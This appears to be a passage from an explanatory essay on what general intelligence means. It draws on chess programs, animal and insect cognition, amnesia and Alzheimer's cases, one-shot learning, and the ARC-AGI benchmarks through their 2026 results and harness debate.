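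If "hard" means hard for people, the first view makes a calculator highly intelligent at arithmetic, which few people would accept. A supporter could instead judge difficulty by how much work the best known method requires. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 one-digit products and some addition, and it always gives the right answer. Chess has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play*, so no machine can check them all, and a player has to estimate which ones are good. By this standard, Deep Blue counts as highly intelligent at its task but a calculator does not. The two differ only in degree, though, because Deep Blue also followed fixed instructions at every step.

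On the second view, the calculator has no intelligence and neither does AlphaZero's finished chess network, but the procedure that trained the network has some. DeepMind devised that procedure for Go, and it later mastered chess and shogi with almost the same settings, though people still had to supply the rules and a way to represent the moves.

The first view fairly describes what people mean by "intelligent at chess", provided they don't also expect ability outside chess. The second is closer to what they mean by general intelligence, and someone could hold both views without contradiction.

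### A bird with an exceptional memory

Animals can be specialists too. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family that lives in the mountains of western North America, survives the winter on pine seeds that it buries in autumn. Stephen Vander Wall and Russell Balda estimated in 1977 that one bird buries between 22,000 and 33,000 seeds in a season. It usually buries a few at a time, so it has thousands of hiding places to remember. In laboratory tests that Balda and Alan Kamil published in 1992, after 285 days nutcrackers still found their seeds more often than chance would predict.

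This ability doesn't seem to come from a better memory for everything. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay on two on-screen memory tests. The nutcrackers did best at remembering where a spot had appeared, but had no such advantage at remembering its colour.

On the first view, the nutcracker is intelligent within one domain, as Deep Blue is. But its skill differs importantly from Deep Blue's because it depends on learning. Evolution gave the bird an excellent memory for places, and it has to learn thousands of new ones every autumn. In this way it resembles the imaginary program that could quickly learn any board game but nothing else.

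Besides remembering places, the nutcracker flies, raises chicks and avoids hawks, because a bird that failed at any of these would leave few descendants. Engineers can build a machine that only plays chess and keep it supplied with electricity, but natural selection favors animals that can do everything survival and breeding require. Specialist animals are therefore poor examples of narrow systems. They have one outstanding ability and many ordinary ones, which makes them more like human savants than chess programs.

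### Are insects general but not very intelligent?

One can argue that insects have broad abilities but are not intelligent. If survival requires many abilities, even an insect should have them. Insects find food, navigate, mate and escape predators in surroundings that change from day to day, yet they do nothing that people would call hard.

The strongest objection is that the behaviour may be more rigid than it looks. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps, much like a very large female. One male persisted while ants were biting him. The beetle's way of recognising a mate had worked because nothing else in its surroundings looked like a female.

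Navigation can depend on similar assumptions. The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight home. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then put some on stilts made of pig bristle and shortened the legs of others before the return journey. The ants on stilts went about 15 metres before searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs went less than 6. The ants apparently measure distance by something like counting steps, which works over any route as long as their legs stay the same length.

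The digger wasp is the most famous example of rigid behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp came out, dragged the cricket back and inspected the burrow again, in one case 40 times. Philosophers and computer scientists have often used the story to illustrate mindless routine. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer pointed out that they usually omit Fabre's finding that wasps from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

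Bees provide better evidence of flexibility. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to enter a maze, note the colour at the entrance and choose the branch marked with the same colour. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns without further training. Other bees that had learned to match smells could also match colours, so the bees had learned a rule closer to "choose the same one" than to "choose blue".

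In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues gave bumblebees a task that no bee faces in nature, moving a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Some bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one the researchers had not glued down. When these observers took their turn with all three balls loose, they usually moved the nearest one rather than simply copying what they had seen.

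The claim that insects are general therefore holds if generality means coping with most of what their normal surroundings demand. It is much weaker if generality means succeeding at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty, because the jewel beetle fails to tell a bottle from a beetle, a task that is easy by most standards. Some of insects' breadth may also come from having a separate built-in routine for each need, much like the bundle of a thousand separate programs. The experiments show that bees have more than this, but bees are among the most capable insects, so these results are weak evidence about beetles.

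### How many tasks is chess?

The case for insects also depends on how it divides up the tasks. If "feeding, navigating, mating and escaping" count as four tasks and chess counts as one, the beetle does 80% of the five tasks and a chess program does 20%. But Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero separately on the 12 most popular chess openings. If each opening counts as a task, the list has 16 entries, and the chess program does 75% of them and the beetle 25%, although neither has changed. A defender of the case for insects could respond by splitting "feeding" into a separate task for each kind of leaf.

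A natural remedy is to count two tasks as different only if learning one leaves a system unable to do the other. The 12 openings would then count as one task, because AlphaZero learned them all together, while chess and shogi would remain separate. Altered versions of chess are harder to classify. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of several versions, including one in which pawns can move only one square at a time. This doesn't show that each version is a new task, since the researchers wanted the best possible play and the original network might have played some of the versions reasonably well.

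The remedy also makes the number of separate tasks depend on the learner. All the rings in the Go attacks pose the same problem for a person, but a ring with a different shape could be a new problem for KataGo, because learning to defend against one shape did not protect it against another. A general learner will find fewer separate tasks in the same world than a narrow one does, so a learner's own count can't be used to measure how general it is.

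People could also weight tasks by how much they matter, as Chollet allows when he leaves the scope to the evaluator. This gives a definite answer but makes generality relative to human interests, which probably favours humans over beetles.

If one system can do everything another can and more, it is broader however the tasks are divided and counted. If the standard for chess is playing legally, an average adult can handle every opening that Deep Blue could, and can also cook and hold a conversation, so the adult is broader on any list that includes cooking. If the standard is beating Kasparov, however, Deep Blue could do something the adult cannot. The adult and the beetle are harder to compare, because the beetle can live on leaves and find a mate by scent, which the adult cannot do however the tasks are split or merged.

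## What do amnesia and Alzheimer's disease show about ability without new learning?

Brain injury and disease provide better evidence than AlphaZero on whether a wide range of abilities can outlast the ability to learn. AlphaZero's finished chess network no longer learns, but it could only ever play chess. People with *anterograde amnesia* can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events but keep most older memories. Alzheimer's disease also usually damages new learning early, but later damages most other abilities.

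### H.M. before and after his operation

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had such severe epilepsy that by the age of 27 he could not work. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. had severe amnesia for the rest of his life.

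*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that H.M.'s IQ was 104 in the month before the operation and 112 in April 1955. The rise might be due to fewer seizures or to ordinary variation between sittings. Many further tests revealed no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. On a memory scale with an average of 100, like the IQ test's, he scored 67.

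At the 1955 examination, H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had just been talking to another doctor, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. When he tried to learn pairs of words, he got none of the hard ones right, and practice didn't help. He forgot each task as soon as he turned to a new one, and he didn't recognise a test he had already taken. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation.

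Scoville had performed similar operations on people with severe mental illness. One of them, a 47-year-old doctor known as D.C., had the same kind of amnesia and an IQ of 122. He had been in hospital for six weeks but believed he had arrived the night before. Half an hour after drawing a dog and an elephant, he didn't recognise the drawings as his own. A woman whose operation spared the hippocampus also had an IQ of 122, but her memory score was 125. These cases make it unlikely that H.M.'s combination of good reasoning and very poor learning was unique to him.

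The combination also lasted. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, H.M.'s IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 at about 71. An IQ compares someone with people of the same age, so his abilities may have declined with ordinary ageing, but he kept up with his peers for more than 40 years. If learning counts as an ability, this is evidence against the version of mutualism in which abilities go on supporting one another in adulthood.

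Researchers disagree about whether his language was entirely normal. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* describes problems with it, but in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) cite tests in which he named pictures about as well as people without amnesia.

### What H.M. could still learn

In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner, Scoville's co-author, reported that H.M. could learn a new movement skill. He traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the page only in a mirror, which makes most people push the pencil the wrong way at first. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although he had no memory of having tried the task before. In a later study he kept the skill for nearly a year. On a maze that he traced by touch, he got faster but did not learn the route, and he made as many wrong turns as ever.

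Practice at star tracing had a lasting effect on H.M., but he could use what he had gained only when someone told him again what to do. People often cite the experiment as proof that skill doesn't depend on knowing facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time. The objection is fair, because without instructions he would not have known what to do with the pencil.

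Learning new facts was much harder for H.M. In one experiment that Duff and colleagues describe, people without amnesia learned eight rare words, such as "quotidian", in about seven trials. H.M. learned none, and the researchers estimated he would have needed 335 trials.

H.M. sometimes learned through years of repetition in daily life what he could not learn in the laboratory. In 1966 he drew an accurate floor plan of the house he had moved into five years after his operation, and he could still draw it in 1977, three years after moving out. O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia*, tested what he knew about people who had become famous since 1953. Given a first name, he supplied the right surname for 12 of 35 people, and further hints nearly doubled that number. When each famous name appeared beside an unknown one, he picked out 87% of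 the famous names, where guessing would have given 50%. For a third of the names he recognised, he knew something that identified the person, such as that Lee Harvey Oswald "assassinated the president". But his knowledge was patchy, and according to Duff and colleagues, he might know that someone was famous without knowing whether the person was a man or a woman.

### K.C. and A.B.

K.C. had a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) report in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* that his IQ stayed in the average range and that he did normally on tests of abstract reasoning, although he had trouble producing words quickly. He could play chess and the piano and explain how to change a tyre. His amnesia was broader than H.M.'s in one respect, because he could not relive any event from his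 life, even from before the accident. With a lot of repetition he learned some new facts and computer terms, but he could rarely use them in an unfamiliar setting.

A.B. was a clinical psychologist whose heart stopped while he was jogging in 1976, when he was 39. His IQ was 119 two years later and again in 1982. Squire, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Neuropsychological and neuropathological observations of a long-studied case of memory impairment*, compared his test scores with those of people without amnesia:

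| | A.B. | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings named, out of 60 | 57 | 55.7 |
| Double meanings explained, out of 65 sentences | 54 | 49 |
| Digits repeated straight away | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Copying a complicated figure, out of 36 | 32 | 31 |
| Redrawing it from memory 5 to 10 minutes later | 4 | 26 |
| Word pairs recalled on the third attempt, out of 10 | 2 | 8.9 |

The tests in the first four rows draw on stored knowledge or on what was in front of him, and he did about as well as other people or better. He fell far behind only when he had to remember something new for a few minutes. He also did well on a card-sorting test in which people work out a hidden rule from feedback and adjust when the rule changes. His verbal IQ was still 122 in 1997. His score on the non-verbal half of the IQ test dropped from 114 to 87 between 1982 and 1991, which Squire and colleagues think was probably because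 he moved slowly. Despite these abilities, he never returned to work.

How much people with amnesia can learn depends on how well the new material fits what they already know. Duff and colleagues describe a game in which four people with amnesia told a friend or spouse how to arrange cards showing abstract shapes. The participants with amnesia made up their own names for the shapes, such as "siesta man" for one that looked like a person leaning against a tree. Over repeated rounds, they got faster and used fewer words, improving at the same rate as people without amnesia. When their partners made up the names instead, they learned little, probably because the link between shape and name seemed arbitrary to them.

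Old knowledge may not survive amnesia as well as the usual tests suggest. Asked to list everything they knew about common things such as shirts, people with amnesia gave about half as many features as people without it. They also did slightly worse on a picture-naming test with 1,458 pictures instead of the usual few dozen. So amnesia can reduce stored knowledge while leaving enough for ordinary conversation and most vocabulary tests.

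Researchers studied these patients for decades largely because the rest of their thinking was so good. The patients are therefore not typical of everyone with a damaged memory. Their cases show that good reasoning and wide knowledge can survive a severe loss of new learning, but not how often this happens.

### The course of Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease develops over many years as two proteins, amyloid and tau, build up in the brain. Doctors usually divide it into a period without obvious symptoms, *mild cognitive impairment* (measurable decline in someone who still lives independently) and *dementia* (decline that interferes with daily life). Öhman, Raket and Schöll (2026), in *Cognitive Trajectories from Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease to Dementia*, used brain scans and reports of everyday functioning to estimate how far the disease had progressed in 1,447 people, then worked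 out when their scores on each test declined. They estimate that about 20 years pass between the first detectable amyloid on a scan and the last stages of dementia.

They counted a test as abnormal once the average score was 1.5 standard deviations worse than that of healthy people of the same age, sex and education:

| Years since amyloid became detectable | Typical condition | Tests that become abnormal |
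|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | No obvious symptoms | Recalling a story after a delay (about year 4) |
| 6 to 14 | Mild cognitive impairment | Learning a list of words, then naming pictures, then joining numbers and letters in alternating order; drawing a clock late in this stage |
| After 14 | Dementia | Repeating a string of digits (about year 16) |

Memory declined first, then planning and language, while spatial abilities declined mainly during dementia. The length of the gaps matters more here than the order. On average, people had trouble retelling a story about 12 years before they had trouble repeating digits.

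Learning may begin to fail years before Alzheimer's dementia is diagnosed. Long, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories and timing of accelerated decline in specific memory domains*, studied 382 people who went on to develop the disease. Each person heard the same 15 words five times and tried to recall them after each reading. The researchers measured learning by subtracting the first score from the fifth. This measure began to fall at an increasing rate about 8.5 years before diagnosis, a year earlier than the total number of words recalled. However, participants were diagnosed an average of only 2.5 years after joining the study, so the 8.5-year estimate relies on few people.

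Both studies used the same North American database, whose researchers diagnose mild cognitive impairment partly by how well volunteers recall a story. People whose language or vision failed before their memory would often not have qualified, so memory may fail first less often in general than it did in these studies.

Evidence from an inherited form of Alzheimer's doesn't have this problem, because family history gives doctors a rough idea of when symptoms will start. According to *Quantitative detection and staging of presymptomatic cognitive decline in familial Alzheimer's disease*, people who had inherited the disease began to forget new stories and word lists unusually fast about a decade before their symptoms were expected. Their non-verbal IQ began to decline later, and their verbal IQ later still.

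### Estimating earlier ability from reading

Doctors often need to know how able a patient was before the illness, but few patients took an IQ test when they were well. Since 1978 many doctors have used reading tests instead. Someone who has never met the word "pint" will probably rhyme it with "mint", so anyone who reads it correctly is likely to know the word. Marier, Dadar and colleagues (2024), in *Irregular word reading as a marker of semantic decline in Alzheimer’s disease*, cite a correlation of 0.69 between one such test and a modern IQ test in healthy adults. If this word knowledge, which is part of crystallized intelligence, remains while other abilities decline, it can help doctors estimate the person's earlier IQ.

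The most direct check used people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11. In *Pronunciation of irregular words is preserved in dementia, validating premorbid IQ estimation* (2004), their childhood scores correlated with how well they pronounced irregular words at about age 80, and the correlation was almost the same in people with dementia (0.63) and without it (0.60). After the researchers adjusted for childhood scores, the two groups' average reading scores did not differ.

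Reading still declines as the disease advances, though less than several other abilities. In the data that Marier and colleagues analysed, healthy people misread an average of 9.1 words, people with late mild cognitive impairment 12.9 and people with Alzheimer's dementia 16.5. Measured in standard deviations of the healthy group, the gap between the healthy and dementia groups is about 0.9 for reading, 2.7 for naming pictures and 3.1 for the test of alternating numbers and letters. The gap is only 1.5 for recalling a list of words after half an hour, but it could not exceed 2.2, because at that point the average person with dementia would recall nothing.

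Some of the reading gap between people with dementia and healthy people may date from childhood, but childhood differences can't explain a decline in the same people over time. Weinborn, Bucks and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of irregular word reading ability as a proxy for premorbid intelligence*, followed 995 people for three years. Reading was stable in people with mild cognitive impairment but declined in those with Alzheimer's dementia. The decline was probably steeper than measured, since 42.6% of the people with dementia could not complete the test at follow-up.

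Overman, Leeworthy and Welsh (2021), in *Estimating premorbid intelligence in people living with dementia*, reviewed 13 studies and cautiously concluded that people with mild dementia generally read about as well as healthy people, while those with moderate dementia did worse on most verbal tests. A reading test is thus a reasonable guide to a person's IQ before dementia while the dementia is mild, but will probably underestimate it later.

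### When something other than memory fails first

Alzheimer's follows a very different pattern in posterior cortical atrophy, a rarer form that often begins in a person's fifties and mainly affects the back of the brain. *Sequences of cognitive decline in typical Alzheimer's disease and posterior cortical atrophy* compared 94 people who had this form with 61 who had typical Alzheimer's, and found that vision declined first in posterior cortical atrophy, while memory declined first in typical Alzheimer's. People with the rarer form may miss an object when they reach for it or lose their place in a line of text. According to *What’s “up”?*, their memory and language often remain good, although some have memory problems early on.

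*Semantic dementia* is a form of frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that damage the front and sides of the brain. It is roughly the reverse of amnesia: people lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean but often keep a fair memory for recent events. Someone with it might describe yesterday's visitors but not know what a kettle is for. Duff and colleagues note that naming tests with as few as 28 pictures reveal the problem, whereas people with amnesia usually pass such tests. *Cognitive trajectories preluding the onset of different dementia entities* reports that tests of naming pictures and listing words by category distinguished people who later developed frontotemporal dementia from those who developed other dementias. This evidence is indirect because frontotemporal dementia includes conditions other than semantic dementia.

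Amnesia alone could mean that learning is harder than using old knowledge and so fails first in any damaged brain. Semantic dementia makes this unlikely, because people with it can lose stored knowledge while still forming new memories. The two abilities therefore depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

### One person at two stages

Suppose Elena, a retired accountant, develops typical Alzheimer's disease. In the early stage, she asks the same question several times in an afternoon and can't remember who visited yesterday. But she can still prepare a set of accounts by the methods she used for 40 years, explain what depreciation is, cook dinner and find the flaw in an argument. If someone shows her a new tax rate, she can apply it correctly while the page is in front of her, but the next day she will need to see the page again.

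Years later she can't prepare accounts or cook, and she needs help with dressing. She speaks only a few words and can't follow a simple explanation, though she still enjoys music and company. These invented scores, out of 10, keep her different abilities apart:

| | Before the illness | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at preparing accounts | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Breadth of everyday tasks | 9 | 8 | 1 |
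| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Learning new facts | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Elena's average falls from 8 to 6 in the early stage. Someone whose abilities had all slipped a little could have the same average but would need different help. H.M.'s scores after his operation would have looked like Elena's early scores, except that his reasoning did not decline and he stayed that way for decades. In the late stage, Elena's scores are no longer evidence of what happens when only learning fails, because almost everything else has failed too.

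### Does general intelligence require new learning?

H.M. was presumably generally intelligent in August 1953, before his operation. Two years later he could still reason, hold a conversation and use most of what he had known about the world, and his IQ was slightly above average, but he had lost nearly all his ability to learn new facts. If general intelligence requires that ability, then the operation ended his general intelligence, which seems wrong for someone who could still do so many different things. The same argument applies less clearly to Elena in the early stage of Alzheimer's, because her reasoning has also started to decline.

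In this argument, general intelligence means only a range of abilities. Elena no longer has it in the late stage, but her worth as a person and her claim to respect and care have not changed.

These cases can show only that general intelligence doesn't require a normal ability to form lasting new knowledge of facts and events. They don't show that it could exist without any learning, because the patients could still learn some things. H.M. learned to trace a star in a mirror and gradually picked up the layout of a house. A.B. could work out a hidden rule from feedback and use it for the rest of the test. Even following a conversation involves taking in something new and keeping it for a while.

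IQ tests also make the argument look stronger than it is. Each item takes only minutes, so the tests barely measure what H.M. had lost. Averaging his IQ of 112 with his memory score of 67 would give about 90. Equal weights are arbitrary, but giving memory no weight has no obvious justification either.

Many ordinary tasks take longer than an IQ test. A juror has to remember last week's evidence, and a psychologist has to remember what a patient talked about a month ago. A.B. knew a great deal of psychology, but he couldn't go back to his job. Amnesia therefore reduces the range of things a person can do, as well as their ability to learn new ones. The reduction looks larger when a list of tasks includes more that last for days or weeks, though notes and reminders help with some of these. But on any reasonable list, H.M. could do far more kinds of things than a narrow system, so it seems right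 to call him generally intelligent, though less so than before his amnesia.

Someone may need learning to gain a wide range of abilities without needing it to keep them. A woman who learned to swim as a child can still swim at 70, even if she could no longer learn a new stroke. A defender of the learning requirement could point out that H.M. had learned his vocabulary, arithmetic and knowledge of the world, but that only explains how he came to have those abilities. He also wasn't just recalling old solutions when he reasoned, because he could solve test problems that he hadn't seen before.

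The distinction matters less to someone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills. By that definition, H.M. lost much of his intelligence for any task that requires remembering new facts overnight, but far less for a puzzle he could finish in one sitting. People who use Chollet's definition and people who use the everyday sense of general intelligence would agree about what H.M. could do, but they would use the word "intelligence" for different parts of it.

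Damage in childhood is a better test of whether people need normal memory to gain general abilities. Duff and colleagues discuss three young people whose hippocampus was damaged, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. All had severe trouble remembering daily events, yet they attended mainstream schools and scored in the low-average to average range on tests of language and factual knowledge. Later laboratory studies found that people with this condition learn new facts more slowly than others but can sometimes catch up if the facts are repeated enough. The three young people evidently gained a wide range of abilities without a normal memory for events, but they did so by learning a great deal over many years, so their cases give no reason to think that a person could become generally intelligent without any lasting learning.

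A preserved ability can also become less useful as the world changes. H.M. didn't properly learn words that entered the dictionary after 1965, and new machines, public figures and customs kept appearing. His IQ barely changed, but with each decade his old knowledge covered a smaller share of what people needed to know. The same would happen to anything that stopped learning in a changing world, which is one reason people compare language models with amnesic patients.

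## Does learning from few examples show general intelligence?

A system that learned quickly would not fall behind a changing world as H.M. did, but it might still lack general intelligence, because a learner can be extremely fast with one kind of material and very poor with another. *Sample efficiency* means how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Chollet's definition of intelligence is very close to this, which can make fast learning look like a sign of general intelligence.

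### Rats that learn from one bad meal

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a flash and a click whenever a rat licked it. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a drug, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. When they later tested the flavour separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, and the rats that had been shocked avoided only the light and noise.

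The light and noise came before the illness as often as the flavour did, and the rats that received shocks showed that rats could learn from light and noise. Rats therefore seem to have a built-in tendency to link illness with taste. Later experiments showed that rats can learn this link from a single pairing of taste and illness, even when the illness starts hours after the meal. This is useful in the wild because food is much more likely to cause sickness than a flash of light is.

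Other species have different tendencies. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues made rats and quail ill after they drank water that was sour, dyed blue or both. The rats learned to avoid only the sour taste, while the quail learned to avoid both and were affected more by the colour, which makes sense for a bird that finds its food by sight.

A rat can learn what makes it ill from a single example, and no learner can be more sample-efficient than that, but the rat learns this fast only about illness. It can do so because it has a strong prior about what causes illness. Any learner that generalizes from one example needs priors, because countless rules fit the example and the learner has to favour some of them. Fast learning is therefore evidence that a learner's priors suit the task. How general the learner is depends on how many different tasks its priors suit.

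### One example of an unfamiliar letter

Programs can also learn quickly within a narrow area. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a test based on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The test-taker saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

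| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues' program | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |

Lake and colleagues' program treated each character as a set of instructions for drawing it. Given an image, the program estimated which pen strokes had probably produced the image, and then how well the same strokes, with some natural variation, would explain each of the 20 candidates. It was trained on 30 other alphabets, including recordings of how people moved the pen, and learned from them which strokes are common and how much they vary. Without that knowledge, its error rate rose to 11%.

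The result was striking at the time, because image-recognition networks usually needed many examples of each category. But the program was narrow. It learned new letters slightly better than people did and could not learn anything else. Its designers had also given it the idea that characters consist of strokes, though people had the benefit of years of reading and writing.

### Puzzles that each have a new rule

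Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that neither stored answers nor knowledge of one subject would help much. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle. Here is an invented one, in which letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

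```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     B B .         B . .         . Y .
          . . .         . R R         . . .
          . . R         . R R         G G G

Output    B B .         . . .         ?
          . . .         . R R
          . . .         . R R
```

Several rules fit the first example, such as "keep the blue shape", "keep the upper shape" and "keep the larger shape". The second example rules out the first two, because the blue cell at the top disappears and the red square below it stays. The solver should therefore keep the green row in the test grid and remove the yellow cell. This takes no special knowledge, but the solver must see touching cells of one colour as a single object. Real ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours.

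The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, was hard for language models for years. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and with 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later reported that, according to OpenAI, this preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

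ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

These scores may overstate how well the systems handle new rules. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), points out that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the correct ones. After millions of these, few test puzzles would be really new to the model. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called green 3 and magenta 6 in its reasoning. That is the standard ARC colour code, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had evidently seen ARC material, though this doesn't show how much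 of its score depended on it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

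The designers also had to make sure that the games differed from one another. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, they asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This partly answers the problem of counting tasks, because it compares the solutions and doesn't depend on who is learning.

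The score for each level compares the number of actions an AI system used with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions:

| Actions the AI system uses | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try many moves in the hope that one works. On official runs, a system that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level has to stop and scores zero for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a system that matched the baseline on the first four levels and failed the last would score 10/15, or about 67%.

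To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Usually about ten people played each game, and each person had one attempt. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best performance of the ten, and the score for each level was capped at 100%.

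The foundation revised both rules in April 2026. The baseline became the median among players who completed the level, and the maximum score for a level rose to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one player's lucky early choice could make the old baseline almost unbeatable. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on most levels could still score below 100% because of one weak level. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, but they would matter more for a system that used nearly as few actions as people did.

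The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. But players finished only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or about 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. A system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical person.

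### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the best result among the leading models. Two newer models did no better that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of this mistake into the second level and never recovered.

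In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI argued that much of the problem lay in the *harness*, the software that controls what a model receives and keeps between moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but without the plans behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries. These changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

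The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to make comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to keep the standard setup for ranking models. But OpenAI's setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

The foundation then began to report both kinds of result, and scores rose steeply:

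| Model, 2026 | Carries forward only its own notes | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 99.9% is not comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although many reports compared them, because the two scores come from different harnesses (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in less than two months.

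GPT-6 Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning kept, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. These figures come from a run that scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games.

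The model's notes partly show how it did this. It wrote down objects, positions and rules in shorthand, then used them to plan a series of moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This is much closer to working out the rules than to winning the first level by luck, as happened in the spring.

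Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, both in November. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

### Closed games and open-ended tasks

By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. Its main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite winning state. In a new job, by contrast, colleagues react differently from day to day, and a person may never find out whether an early decision was right.

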